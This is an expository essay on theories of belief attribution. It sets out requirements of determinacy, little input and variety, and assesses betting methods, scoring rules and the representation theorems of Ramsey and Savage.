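# Interpreting an agent's beliefs: the requirements of determinacy, little input and variety, and which accounts meet them

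## What it means to interpret an agent's beliefs, and the three requirements

A theory of belief attribution is an account of which beliefs an agent has, given its behaviour and whatever else an interpreter knows about it. The agent may be a person, an animal or an artificial system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief, roughly, as the attitude of taking something to be the case. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that there is a coffee mug on the desk. An observer can see an agent's behaviour but not its beliefs, and the theories differ over how far behaviour settles what the agent believes. Philosophers of mind study belief attribution to learn what having a belief consists in, and decision theorists have supplied most of the formal tools.

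### One choice, many explanations

Suppose Ana takes an umbrella as she leaves the house. Her belief that it will rain explains this only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and wants to stay dry. Someone who enjoys getting wet could expect the same rain and leave the umbrella at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case against attempts to define each belief by a characteristic behaviour, since any such definition has to mention the agent's other beliefs and her desires.

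Inferring the belief from the behaviour is just as hard. Ana might think rain unlikely but carry the umbrella because she dreads rain. She might expect fierce sun and want shade, or she might be returning the umbrella to a neighbour.

Decision theorists describe such cases with two sorts of number, which Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces as follows. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty that something is so, 0 is certainty that it is not, and 1/2 is complete indecision. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and it takes in everything that moves her, from bodily cravings to moral principles. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes O, each weighted by the agent's credence in the state of the world S that would bring it about:

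EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

A rational agent, on the standard theory, chooses an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other.

Suppose Ana finds carrying the umbrella a nuisance, with utility −1 whatever the weather. Leaving it has utility 0 if the day stays dry and −w if it rains, and her credence in rain is p. Then taking it has expected utility −1 and leaving it has expected utility −p × w, so she takes it whenever p × w is greater than 1. People with very different credences and utilities can satisfy that condition.

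| Credence in rain | Utility of getting wet | Expected utility of leaving it | Expected utility of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| 0.02 | −100 | −2 | −1 |

The bottom row might describe someone who is nearly sure the day will be dry but has the only copy of a manuscript in her bag. Any credence in rain above zero is compatible with taking the umbrella if w is large enough. Watching more choices of the same kind does not help much. If we made the umbrella heavier until Ana left it behind, we would learn the product p × w, but not p or w individually. To separate them, we need a different kind of choice, such as bets on rain whose prizes she values equally whatever the weather, and some reason to think she does value them equally.

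Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, sets out an argument by the philosopher David Lewis that even a lifetime of observation would not settle what an agent believes. Suppose three possible worlds are exactly alike in everything the agent ever does and everything his senses ever register. On one interpretation, his credences in them are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the values he places on them are 3, 6 and 9. On a rival interpretation, the credences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and the values are 7, 7 and 5. On both, the three worlds together get a credence of 0.6, and their credence-weighted average value is 7. Since no option open to the agent and no evidence he could receive separates these worlds, both interpretations yield the same choices for as long as he lives. Yet he thinks the third world is the most likely of the three on the first interpretation, and is certain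 that it is not actual on the second.

### Preferences, representation theorems and radical interpretation

Decision theorists usually treat preferences as an intermediate step between choices and credences. An agent's preferences are her ranking of options or propositions. A single choice shows at most which of the available options she ranks highest, not her full ranking. The traditional remedy is to ask about hypothetical choices, such as which of two options she would take if they were the only ones. Philosophers and economists dispute how far these hypothetical choices amount to her preferences.

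A representation theorem starts from the agent's preference ranking. In Elliott's general form, expected-utility theory is a function that takes each pair of credences and utilities to the preferences the pair would produce. The theorem shows that any preferences satisfying certain axioms come from at least one such pair. The axioms include completeness (the agent can compare any two options) and transitivity (if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C). The uniqueness part of the theorem concerns how many pairs would produce the same preferences. In the strongest cases there is only one, apart from changes to the utility scale. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them changes only the scale, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

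Such theorems attracted Lewis and Donald Davidson, who used them in radical interpretation. The radical interpreter knows every physical fact about a person, including her surroundings, her history and what she would do in other circumstances. The interpreter starts out knowing nothing about what anyone believes, wants or means, and has to work that out.

### Three requirements on a theory of attribution

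We can write any theory of attribution as a rule, R. Its inputs are a record of behaviour, b, and side information, s, which is whatever else the theory allows the interpreter to use. The rule returns R(b, s), the set of belief states that the agent may have according to the theory. A belief state specifies everything the agent believes, usually as an assignment of credences. The set can have many members, one, or none. If it has none, the theory does not interpret the agent.

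*Determinacy* requires that R(b, s) never contain more than one belief state, apart from harmless changes of scale. That state may be vague. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson 2021) describes an imaginary agent, Karla. If she has no exact opinion about how likely rain is, the true interpretation of her will be inexact on that point too. Determinacy fails when she has a definite opinion and the rule still returns two definite and incompatible ones.

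*Little input* is a requirement on s, and it has two parts: the side information should be small in amount, and none of it should presuppose the agent's mental states. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, gives the reason for the ban on mental information. An interpreter who starts out knowing the subject's beliefs and desires will certainly end up knowing them, but this is trivial. Byrne is otherwise generous, and lets his interpreter know about sweating, blinking and reddening ears if these are relevant. He also shows how mental input can start a regress. Imagine, in a variation on an example of Christopher Peacocke's, a human body that a computer on Mars controls, and suppose the interpreter cannot tell whether the body has beliefs until she knows whether the Martians in charge are thinkers. The Martians might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians, and she never gets to begin.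 (Byrne's own view is that the Martians' intentions are a dispensable part of the story.)

*Variety* requires that R(b, s) be non-empty for a wide range of possible behaviour, and that different behaviour be able to yield different beliefs. Cherniak (1981) had already made part of this demand in *Minimal Rationality*, where he asked how rational a creature must be to have beliefs at all, and objected that philosophers of psychology had accepted highly idealised conceptions of rationality without much scrutiny.

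The three names are just for convenience. Philosophers have made these demands under other names and for different purposes, more often separately than together. Elliott (2015), in *Representation Theorems and the Grounds of Intentionality*, comes close to making all three together. He wants to characterise credences through preferences, asks whether existing theorems could do this in wholly non-mental terms, and looks for conditions that ordinary people could meet. His theorem covers agents whose credences violate the laws of probability, and agents whose credences differ between logically equivalent propositions.

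Psychologists ask a different question, namely which of an agent's many beliefs people mention when they explain what she did, and they use other criteria to answer it. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) had participants watch an agent collect keys hidden in boxes and then rank statements about what the agent believed was in them. Their model scores each statement for accuracy, informativity and causal relevance to the agent's actions. These criteria presuppose a model of how beliefs lead to actions, and a theory of attribution has to justify such a model.

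### Why no single requirement is enough

It is easy to satisfy some of the requirements if we ignore the rest. For example, a permissive rule returns every credence function that fits the agent's behaviour when combined with some utility function. We applied this rule to Ana above. It needs no side information and returns something for nearly everyone, but it only narrows Ana's credence in rain to somewhere above 0.

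At the other extreme is a uniform rule that assigns every agent the same beliefs, including, say, a credence of 0.5 in rain. The rule is fully determinate, and the interpreter need not know anything to apply it. Behaviour can't refute it, because we can always adjust the desires we assign to fit what the agent does. We conclude that Ana minds getting wet by more than 2 units if she takes the umbrella, and by no more than 2 if she leaves it. The problem is that nothing Ana does could change the beliefs we assign her, which is why variety has to include the clause about different behaviour yielding different beliefs.

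A more sensible proposal is to ask people what they believe and take sincere answers at face value. This works well in daily life, and it can even deliver exact credences if people will state numbers. But as a theory of attribution, it presupposes most of the knowledge it needs. A sincere speaker says what she believes, so the interpreter cannot identify sincere answers without already knowing something about the speaker's beliefs. The interpreter must also know what the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. Taking his words at face value gives the wrong result, and we need to know his fears to see why. The proposal also attributes no beliefs to animals, because they make no reports, yet Schwarz holds that many animals have an inner representation of their environment that a credence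 function can usefully model.

Finally, consider a rule that interprets only perfectly coherent agents. If an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms of a representation theorem with a strong uniqueness result, the rule returns her unique credences. Otherwise it returns the empty set. The rule is determinate for the agents it covers and needs no information beyond their preferences. But a man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea violates transitivity, so the rule assigns him no beliefs about anything. If Cherniak is right that creatures can fall well short of ideal rationality and still have beliefs, the rule fails to assign beliefs to nearly all the creatures that have them.

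### Finding out what someone believes, and what makes it so

Each requirement can be read in two ways, depending on whether the theory is meant to explain how an observer could find out what Ana believes or what makes it true that she believes it. Lewis explicitly meant the second. In a passage that Byrne quotes, he says he is not describing any real-life task of finding out about someone's beliefs, and asks instead, "how do the facts determine these facts?"

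The difference matters most when two belief states fit an agent equally well. An observer who is trying to find out what the agent believes might settle the question by getting to know the agent better or talking frankly with them. But if the theory is about what makes the attribution true, and the interpreter has already used every fact that is relevant under the theory, then either the agent has no determinate belief on the matter or the theory is incomplete. Dennett and Davidson accept that in at least some cases there is no fact about which of two interpretations is correct. Lewis was stricter. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report that he would tolerate indeterminacy that reflects real confusion in the agent, such as in the desires of a compulsive thief, but took anything worse as a sign that we had not yet found all the constraints.

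Using side information about an agent's mental states is harmless when the aim is only to find out what the agent believes. For example, a psychologist who gives her subjects instructions in a shared language can rely on facts about what they understand. But an account of what belief is would be circular if it relied on such facts.

Someone who has recently lost all power of movement illustrates the requirement of variety. He still believes that it is raining, though he will not reach for an umbrella. A method for finding out beliefs has a gap here. Interpretivism, the type of theory on which having beliefs consists in being interpretable, has a worse problem, since it seems to imply that he has no beliefs. Its defenders have to appeal to what he would do if he recovered. On Byrne's formulation, someone believes a proposition if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute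 that belief to her. But he denies that this explains what the belief consists in, because the interpreter has beliefs of her own, which the formula does not explain. It does guarantee that nobody has beliefs that an ideal interpreter would not discover.

Work on artificial systems often addresses only how to find out what an agent believes. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that infers an agent's desires, beliefs and goal from the route it takes. The early part of a route fits several explanations, so the model also draws on regularities it has learned from other routes. The researchers can check its answers because the true beliefs and desires are recorded in their controlled setting, and they do not claim that behaviour alone would identify those beliefs and desires. They also concede that the question of what the agent believes is not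 well defined unless its behaviour comes from beliefs and desires of the kind they assume, or can at least be represented as if it did.

### The trilemma of Hattiangadi and Stefánsson

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask what makes attributions true. They target an argument for physicalism, here the view that the physical truths settle all the truths about what people believe, desire and mean. If a radical interpreter could deduce Karla's beliefs from the physical truths, together with principles of interpretation that we can know without further evidence, that would vindicate physicalism about her beliefs. They assume that there is a fact of the matter about what Karla believes, and they set two conditions that any successful account must meet.

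The deviance condition is that the account must rule out every possible world that is physically just like ours, with nothing added, but in which Karla believes something different or nothing at all. If the interpreter leaves even one such world open, the physical truths have not settled what she believes. The circularity condition is that the explanation must end with mental facts that depend directly on physical ones. For instance, someone who explains the meanings of words by speakers' intentions must still explain those intentions.

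A representation theorem looks made for the job. Preferences go in and credences come out, and if we could read preferences off physical behaviour both conditions would be within reach. The trilemma is that every existing theorem fails in at least one of three ways:

- *Underdetermination*: the same preferences fit several credence functions, which disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find this fault in the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, the one that Lewis and Davidson relied on.
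- *Inapplicability*: the axioms are so demanding that no actual agent comes close to satisfying them, and ideally rational agents may not either. Leonard Savage's theorem is their main example.
- *Inaccessibility*: the theorem needs facts about the agent that the interpreter could not get from the physical truths, as happens with two well-known repairs to Jeffrey's theory.

These failures have a common source. If decision theory is to describe what it takes to have beliefs at all, its axioms must be weak enough for every believer to satisfy, even foolish ones. But weak axioms on preference determine only the products of credence and utility. This is the same problem as with Ana's p × w, and it arises here even with a complete ranking of propositions. To separate credence from utility, a theorist must either strengthen the axioms, which would exclude ordinary agents, or use further information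 about the agent's mind.

Underdetermination is a failure of determinacy in almost exactly the sense defined above. Inaccessibility corresponds to only half of little input, because it concerns the kind of information an interpreter uses and not the amount. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give their interpreter every physical truth in the world and object only to information of the wrong kind. A theory that required a complete record of Karla's neurons would pass their test, although it would not help anyone learn her beliefs from little more than her behaviour.

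Inapplicability and variety correspond even less closely. Inapplicability concerns how hard it is for actual agents to satisfy the axioms, while variety concerns the range of possible behaviour that a theory can interpret and distinguish. The rule for perfectly coherent agents distinguishes infinitely many coherent patterns of preference, yet it may apply to nobody alive. The uniform rule applies to everybody but doesn't distinguish any pattern of behaviour from another.

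The trilemma rests on a survey of existing theorems, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson grant that they have not ruled out a decision theory that would succeed. They still call it foolhardy to hope for one, because they think the difficulty lies in the task itself. This claim is less secure than the survey. It depends on the assumption that the theorem must be applied first, to behaviour described only in physical terms, before any other principle of interpretation can help. Lewis also had a principle of charity, which favours interpretations on which the agent is reasonable, but they reply that nobody can apply it without first knowing the agent's evidence and prior beliefs. Six years earlier, Elliott's thesis had similarly found that no theorem then available would reduce credences and utilities to non-mental facts. He concluded that such a reduction would need a new kind of theorem, and he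 went on to defend a weaker position, on which preferences help to characterise credences and utilities without reducing them to anything physical.

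## Reading credences from bets: de Finetti and Ramsey

Ana's umbrella revealed only the product of her credence in rain and her dislike of getting wet. Bets seem to avoid this problem, because whoever offers a bet also chooses the prizes. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, based an account of credence on this idea in 1937. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If Ana is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 70p, her credence in rain is 0.7. In general, an agent's credence in a proposition p is the price she puts on a ticket that pays if p is true, divided by the prize.

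### What the price of a ticket depends on

This only works if the agent values money in a particular way. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, starts from utilities instead of prices. If an agent maximises expected utility, and her credences in p and in not-p add up to 1, then

Cr(p) = (U(ticket) − U(£0)) / (U(£1) − U(£0))

For someone with credence 2/3 in p, for example, the ticket's utility is two thirds of the way from that of nothing to that of the prize. Elliott calls this the betting formula. To get de Finetti's method, we must also assume that differences in utility are proportional to differences in money, so that £0.70 is worth seven tenths as much to the agent as £1.

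Suppose that Bea has no other wealth, that her utility for a sum of money is its square root, and that her credence in p is 0.5. Someone gives her a ticket that pays £100 if p is true. Its expected utility is 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5, the same as the utility of £25 for certain, so she values the ticket at £25. De Finetti's method therefore gives her a credence of 0.25 in p. She would put the same price on a ticket that pays £100 if p is false, so the method also gives her a credence of 0.25 in not-p. These credences add up to only 0.5, although her actual credences add up to 1. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount and has incoherent credences of 0.25 in both p and not-p would set the same prices as Bea.

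The usual advice is to keep the stakes small. This doesn't help with Bea, who would value a £1 ticket at 25p. It would help if she were rich. With £10,000 in the bank and the same utility function, she would sell the £100 ticket for about £49.94, giving a reading of 0.499. But we can't know that this price is trustworthy without knowing how she values money at that level of wealth, which is a fact about her mind.

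A price can mislead in other ways. Money may be worth more to Bea if p is true than if it is false, which is also a problem for Savage's theory. She may enjoy gambling, or disapprove of it. The offer itself may also change her credence, since a stranger who is keen to bet against rain may have seen the forecast.

### Ramsey's order of measurement

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already dealt with the problem of Bea's square root in "Truth and Probability", published posthumously in 1931. He proposed measuring utilities first and using them to measure credences. But we learn about utilities from gambles, and we can't infer anything definite about them from a gamble unless we know the agent's credence in the event that decides it. Ramsey therefore needed one event for which he could find the agent's credence without knowing any utilities.

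He looked for it among ethically neutral propositions. A proposition is ethically neutral for an agent if its truth or falsity does not matter to her in itself. The name is a little misleading, because all her desires count, not only her moral ones. For most people, the proposition that a coin in the next room landed heads is ethically neutral, but the proposition that their football team won is not.

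Let h be an ethically neutral proposition, and let x and y be two prizes of which Bea prefers x. We offer her a choice between x if h and y if not, and the same gamble with the prizes swapped. If she thinks h more likely than not, she will want the better prize to depend on h. If she is indifferent, then

Cr(h) × u(x) + (1 − Cr(h)) × u(y) = Cr(h) × u(y) + (1 − Cr(h)) × u(x)

which we can rearrange as (2Cr(h) − 1) × (u(x) − u(y)) = 0. Since she prefers x to y, the second factor isn't zero, and so Cr(h) must be 1/2. The argument needs h to be neutral because otherwise x might be worth more to her with h than without it, and u(x) would not be the same number on both sides.

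We can use h to compare differences in utility. Suppose Bea is indifferent between the gambles "a if h, d if not" and "b if h, c if not". Since her credence in h is 1/2, it follows that u(a) + u(d) = u(b) + u(c), so a is better than b by exactly as much as c is better than d. An outcome that she finds as good as the gamble "a if h, c if not" must lie halfway between a and c. We are free to choose the zero and the unit of the scale, so let u(a) = 10 and u(c) = 0. The midpoint then has utility 5, the midpoint of the lower half has 2.5, and by further halving we can place other outcomes between a and c as precisely as we like. Suppose that b has utility 3.

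Now take any proposition p about which we want to know her credence, and suppose she finds b for certain exactly as good as a if p and c if not. (When p matters to her, as rain on her wedding day would, we have to describe a and c fully enough to include the weather.) The gamble's expected utility must be u(b), so

Cr(p) = (u(b) − u(c)) / (u(a) − u(c)) = (3 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.3

The choice of scale makes no difference. If we double all the utilities and add 5, we get (11 − 5) / (25 − 5), which is again 0.3.

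This gives the right result for Bea. She would value a £100 ticket on h at £25, so £25 lies halfway between nothing and £100 on her utility scale. She also values her ticket on p at £25, so her credence in p is 0.5. We can work this out without already knowing that her utility for money is a square-root function.

### The agents Ramsey's theorem covers

Ramsey's representation theorem gives eight conditions on preferences under which this procedure works. One is that there is an ethically neutral proposition with credence 1/2. Others ensure that there are enough outcomes to build the scale. Elliott notes that if an agent's preferences satisfy all eight, and she maximises expected utility in the way the theorem assumes, only one set of credences could have produced them.

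The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that Ramsey's definition presupposes that credences in p and not-p add up to 1. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in both h and not-h, and weights each prize by her credence in the proposition it depends on. She would be indifferent to swapping the prizes, so the test gives her credence 1/2 in h. The test therefore cannot detect this kind of incoherence.

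Ramsey did not think that everyone satisfies his conditions. As Elliott points out, he argued against having incoherent credences, which would have been pointless if nobody could have them. But he never explained in any detail how to measure the credences of people who do. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript from 1929, he gave up the psychological reading of his theory and instead took probability as a consistency condition on the view that we act to maximise expected utility. On this later reading, it is less clear that the number 0.3 represents anything about Bea's state of mind.

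### Scoring rules

Economists who want to know what people believe usually ask for a number and pay according to its accuracy. A scoring rule fixes the payment for each stated credence q, depending on whether p turns out to be true. The rule is proper if an agent who maximises her expected score always does best by stating her true credence. The quadratic rule pays

- 1 − (1 − q)² if p is true,
- 1 − q² if p is false.

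For an agent whose true credence is c, the expected score is 1 − c + c² − (q − c)². Only the last term depends on q, so her expected score is highest when q = c. Raising q by a small amount changes the payment in the same way as buying a few more of de Finetti's tickets on p at the price q, so the agent should keep raising q until the price reaches her credence.

If the score is a sum of money, Bea's problem returns. With a credence of 0.8 and her square-root utility, she would do best to state about 0.74. Economists therefore often use a binarized scoring rule, which rewards the agent with a chance of winning a fixed prize. A score of 0.84, for example, gives her an 84 per cent chance. The only outcomes are winning and not winning, so the shape of her utility for money no longer matters. Anyone who wants the prize and maximises expected utility should state her true credence.

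### Do people then state their credences?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. A stated belief is hard to check against the belief itself, so they asked about a probability that the participants already knew. In each of ten rounds, either a red urn or a blue urn was selected, and participants learned the chance that it was the red one, such as 2 in 10. They then stated how likely they thought it was that the selected urn was red. Everybody read that an accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning the $8 prize.

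The groups differed in how much they knew about the payments. One group of 60 saw the exact chances of winning for each guess. A group of 59 also had a calculator that combined these chances into an overall chance of winning. Two more groups of 60 saw no figures, though one of them read a short description of how the payment worked. In the table, a report counts as false if it differed at all from the given chance.

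| What participants knew about the payments | False reports when the chance was 0.5 | False reports at other chances | Reports at other chances that moved towards 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description without figures | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 23.8% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

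So people were less truthful when they could see the incentives to be truthful. Of those who saw the exact chances, 85 per cent made at least one false report. Another group learned their chance of winning only after each round, and their false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.1 per cent in the last two.

The incentives may explain this. Someone who knows that the chance of red is 0.8 and says so has a 96 per cent chance of the prize if the urn is red and a 36 per cent chance if it is blue. If she says 0.7, these become 91 and 51 per cent. Her overall chance falls only from 84 to 83 per cent, which costs her 8 cents on average with a prize of $8, but her chance is much better if the urn is blue. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50 per cent because this guaranteed a 75 per cent chance either way. Others seem to have had trouble combining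 the two chances, since the calculator helped. Danz and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the false reports at chances other than 0.5 to this trouble, 37 per cent to other features of the incentives, and the remaining 38 per cent to the task itself.

They also showed that the distortion can change the result of a study. When they repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition without showing the incentives, women's estimates of their chance of coming first were 15 percentage points lower than men's, after adjusting for performance. When they showed the incentives, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

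Danz and colleagues found the same problem with the quadratic rule as with the binarized rule. False reports rose from 25.6 to 39.2 per cent when participants could see the incentives. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, also found more false reports with visible incentives under the BDM procedure, in which participants in effect state what chance of winning they would value as much as a ticket on p. Participants spent as much time on the task whether or not they could see the incentives, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed such experiments and concluded that the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original Pittsburgh data,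 which can test the analysis but not whether other people would behave the same way.

Disbelief in what participants had heard about the urns does not seem to explain the false reports, since participants who saw no figures mostly repeated the chance they had heard, and there is no reason to think that they were more trusting than the rest. This makes reports hard to interpret, because someone who states a credence of 0.7 may have that credence, or may have a credence of 0.8 and be hedging. The most accurate reports came from people who knew little more about the incentives than that honesty was the best policy. Relying on such reports is close to asking people what they believe and trusting the answer, which already assumes that we can recognise a sincere speaker.

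### A monk with no preferences

All of these methods need an agent who cares about something. In 2007 the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a Zen monk who does not. He is confident that the mountain he sees is Everest and not K2, but offering him bets won't reveal this, "for he is indifferent among all things". If such a monk is conceivable, they argued, any account that makes preferences part of the concept of credence is wrong. They preferred to treat credence as a primitive notion.

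Elliott thinks people miss the point when they reply, as they often do, that nobody could be so indifferent and that even the monk would surely prefer an end to suffering to a kick in the shins. He imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who have different credences and no basic desires. Every outcome has the same utility for them, so every gamble does too, whatever their credences are. Their preferences are therefore identical, and we couldn't use them to tell which monk is which. Even if we ruled out monks, the preferences of some less indifferent agents would still fit more than one set of credences, as later sections show.

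Elliott accepts that an agent's actual preferences at a time do not always fix her credences, but he denies that Ramsey needed them to. Ramsey called the degree of a belief a causal property of it, and a cause can be present in circumstances where it has no effect. So Elliott asks what effects the monks' credences would have if their credences stayed the same but their desires changed. David Lewis had proposed testing agents in general by giving them new evidence, but that would not work for the monks, because no news makes a difference to someone who wants nothing.

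Suppose Zee's credence in an avalanche is 0.3 and Zed's is 0.6, and both acquire the utilities from Bea's example, with a at 10, b at 3 and c at 0. Zee would then be indifferent between getting b for certain and a gamble that yields a if there is an avalanche and c if not. Zed would value the gamble at 6 and take it. So the difference in the monks' credences affects what they would do, though not what they actually do.

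This is a single desire, and Zed might show Zee's pattern of preferences if he had some other desires. Elliott therefore considers all possible desires at once. He imagines a transparent robot, Robo, with one compartment that holds its beliefs and another that holds its desires. We don't know what any setting of either compartment means, but we know that Robo follows a decision theory much like expected-utility theory, as its designers intended. For each setting of the belief compartment, we record the preferences Robo would have under every setting of the desire compartment. We then look for a credence function that would produce the same collection of preference patterns when combined with every possible set of desires. If different credence functions always produce different collections, at most one will match. The collections can overlap, and all of them include a monk's empty preferences,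 as long as no two are identical.

Elliott gives a reason to expect that they are never the same, along the lines of the avalanche example, but he doesn't prove it. A proof would depend on the details of the decision theory. Human beings pose a further difficulty, because they have no labelled compartments and, as Elliott says, do not follow any such theory exactly. If we gave a real monk something to lose in an avalanche, he might start to study the snow, and then his credences would change along with his desires. Still, the example answers Eriksson and Hájek's general claim. An account can define credences by their connection with preferences and allow for monks who have no preferences, provided it counts the preferences they would have.

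### How the methods meet the three requirements

De Finetti's method always returns a single number for a given price, but this satisfies determinacy only if we know that utility is proportional to money. Without that information, Bea's price of £25 fits a credence of 0.5 as well as one of 0.25. The method does better on variety, because it assigns credences to anyone who puts prices on tickets, even someone whose prices for p and not-p add up to more than the prize.

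Ramsey gives up some of that variety, because his theorem covers only agents who satisfy its conditions. For those agents, he achieves determinacy without assuming how they value money. But he needs a much longer record of their preferences, including preferences between gambles that nobody will ever offer. The record must also describe the gambles as the agent understands them. If we tell Bea that she will get £100 if it rains, her choice bears on her credence in rain only if she knows what we mean and expects us to pay. These are facts about her beliefs, so Ramsey's method does not fully satisfy the requirement of little input either, at least when we have to describe the gambles to her in words.

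Elliott's reply makes the monks' credences determinate too, but it requires even more information. We would have to know which internal states function as beliefs and desires, and what the agent would prefer under every combination of them. This need not be circular if we can identify the states without first knowing what they represent, as we can with Robo. But it is far more than anyone could learn by watching a monk look across a valley. Elliott acknowledges this, because he is asking what it is to have a credence and sets aside how we might discover one by observing choices.

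## Savage's theorem: unique credences from choices among acts

Ramsey's method needs an ethically neutral proposition that the agent considers as likely as not, but the method that the American statistician Leonard Savage presented in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) does not. Savage separated what an agent is uncertain about from what she cares about, and derived both credences and utilities from her preferences among acts. Ramsey's theory was little known at the time, and it was Savage's system that made this approach to probability widely known, as Gaifman and Liu (2017) explain in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*.

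### States, consequences and acts

Savage's own example is about making an omelette. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish the cooking. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. This example has two states, because the egg is either good or rotten. An event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, which Savage suggests we could also call a state of the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so each row of this table is an act.

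| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

The scheme can also represent further uncertainties and later choices. If John isn't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, we split each state in two, according to whether it would. If he would make toast after ruining the omelette, then "break into bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong" is one act, since Savage treats a whole plan as a single decision.

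With two states and six consequences, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible functions. John can perform only three of them, but Savage needs him to rank all 36. Savage also needs many more than two states, because preferences over a finite set of events usually fit a range of credences. If we add a draw from 100 numbered tickets, there are 200 states and 6²⁰⁰ functions, a number with 156 digits.

### The axioms

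Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, gives names to most of Savage's seven axioms. In plain words, they are:

1. *Ordering*: John can compare any two acts, and his preferences are transitive.
2. *Sure-thing principle*: if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to which act he prefers.
3. *State independence*: if he prefers one consequence to another, he still prefers it given any event that he does not treat as impossible.
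4. *Probability principle*: if he would rather have a prize depend on one event than on another, this is so whatever the prize.
5. *Non-triviality*: he is not indifferent between all acts. This excludes the Zen monk.
6. *Non-atomicity*: if he prefers one act to another, we can divide the states into finitely many events so small that changing either act on any one of them, to any consequence at all, would not affect his preference.
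7. *Dominance*: if he likes an act at least as much as each consequence that a second act could have, he likes it at least as much as the second act. Savage needs this only for acts with infinitely many consequences.

The sixth axiom rules out a consequence so terrible that John would never accept even the tiniest chance of it. Bradley regards transitivity and the sure-thing principle as the only clear candidates for principles of rational preference. Savage includes several of the other axioms because he needs them for the proof.

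### From bets to a probability function

John prefers £10 to nothing. Suppose we let him choose between a bet that pays £10 if the egg is good and a bet that pays £10 if the draw produces one of the tickets from 1 to 80. If he prefers the first bet, he considers a good egg more probable than those tickets. In general, event A is more probable than event B for an agent if she would rather have a prize depend on A than have the same prize depend on B. We don't need to know how much she values the prize. If x is the prize and y is what she gets otherwise, the difference in expected utility between the two bets is

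(Cr(A) − Cr(B)) × (u(x) − u(y))

The second factor is positive because she prefers x to y, so her choice reveals the sign of the first.

The axioms guarantee that this ordering of events is complete and transitive, and that A and B keep their order when an event that overlaps with neither is added to both. De Finetti had listed such conditions in 1937 as what we mean by "more probable". These conditions are not enough to yield numerical probabilities. Mathematicians later found orderings of events over just five states that satisfy all of them but fit no probability function.

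Savage's sixth axiom solves the problem by supplying small events to measure with. Savage calls a partition of the states into n events almost uniform if any r of the events are together no more probable than any r + 1. The probability of any r of them must lie between (r − 1)/n and (r + 1)/n. If a good egg is at least as probable as some r of the events and no more probable than some r + 1, its probability lies between (r − 1)/n and (r + 2)/n. This range is 3/n wide, which is 0.03 for 100 events and 0.00003 for 100,000. Since the axioms guarantee almost uniform partitions with as many events as we like, only one number can satisfy all these limits.

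To build the partitions, Savage divides an event into two roughly equal parts and a remainder, then repeatedly moves at least half of the remainder into the two parts. The remainder eventually becomes less probable than any event that John takes seriously. In the last step, Savage combines infinitely many pieces, so John must have preferences about bets on uncountably many events. Gaifman and Liu avoid this step by repeatedly dividing the parts to form a tree and shrinking all the remainders together, so their version works with a countable collection of events.

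Now suppose John doesn't care which ticket a prize depends on, and finds the bet on a good egg exactly as attractive as a bet on any 90 of the 100 tickets. His credence that the egg is good is then 0.9. To find his utilities, we set nothing at 0 and £10 at 10. If he finds a six-egg omelette for certain just as good as £10 on any 50 tickets, the omelette has utility 5. Measuring the other consequences in the same way might give these results:

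| Act | Utility if good | Utility if rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 5 | −2 | 4.3 |
| Break into saucer | 4.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Throw away | 3.9 | 4 | 3.91 |

So John uses the saucer. He would break the egg straight into the bowl only if his credence that it is good were above 0.95.

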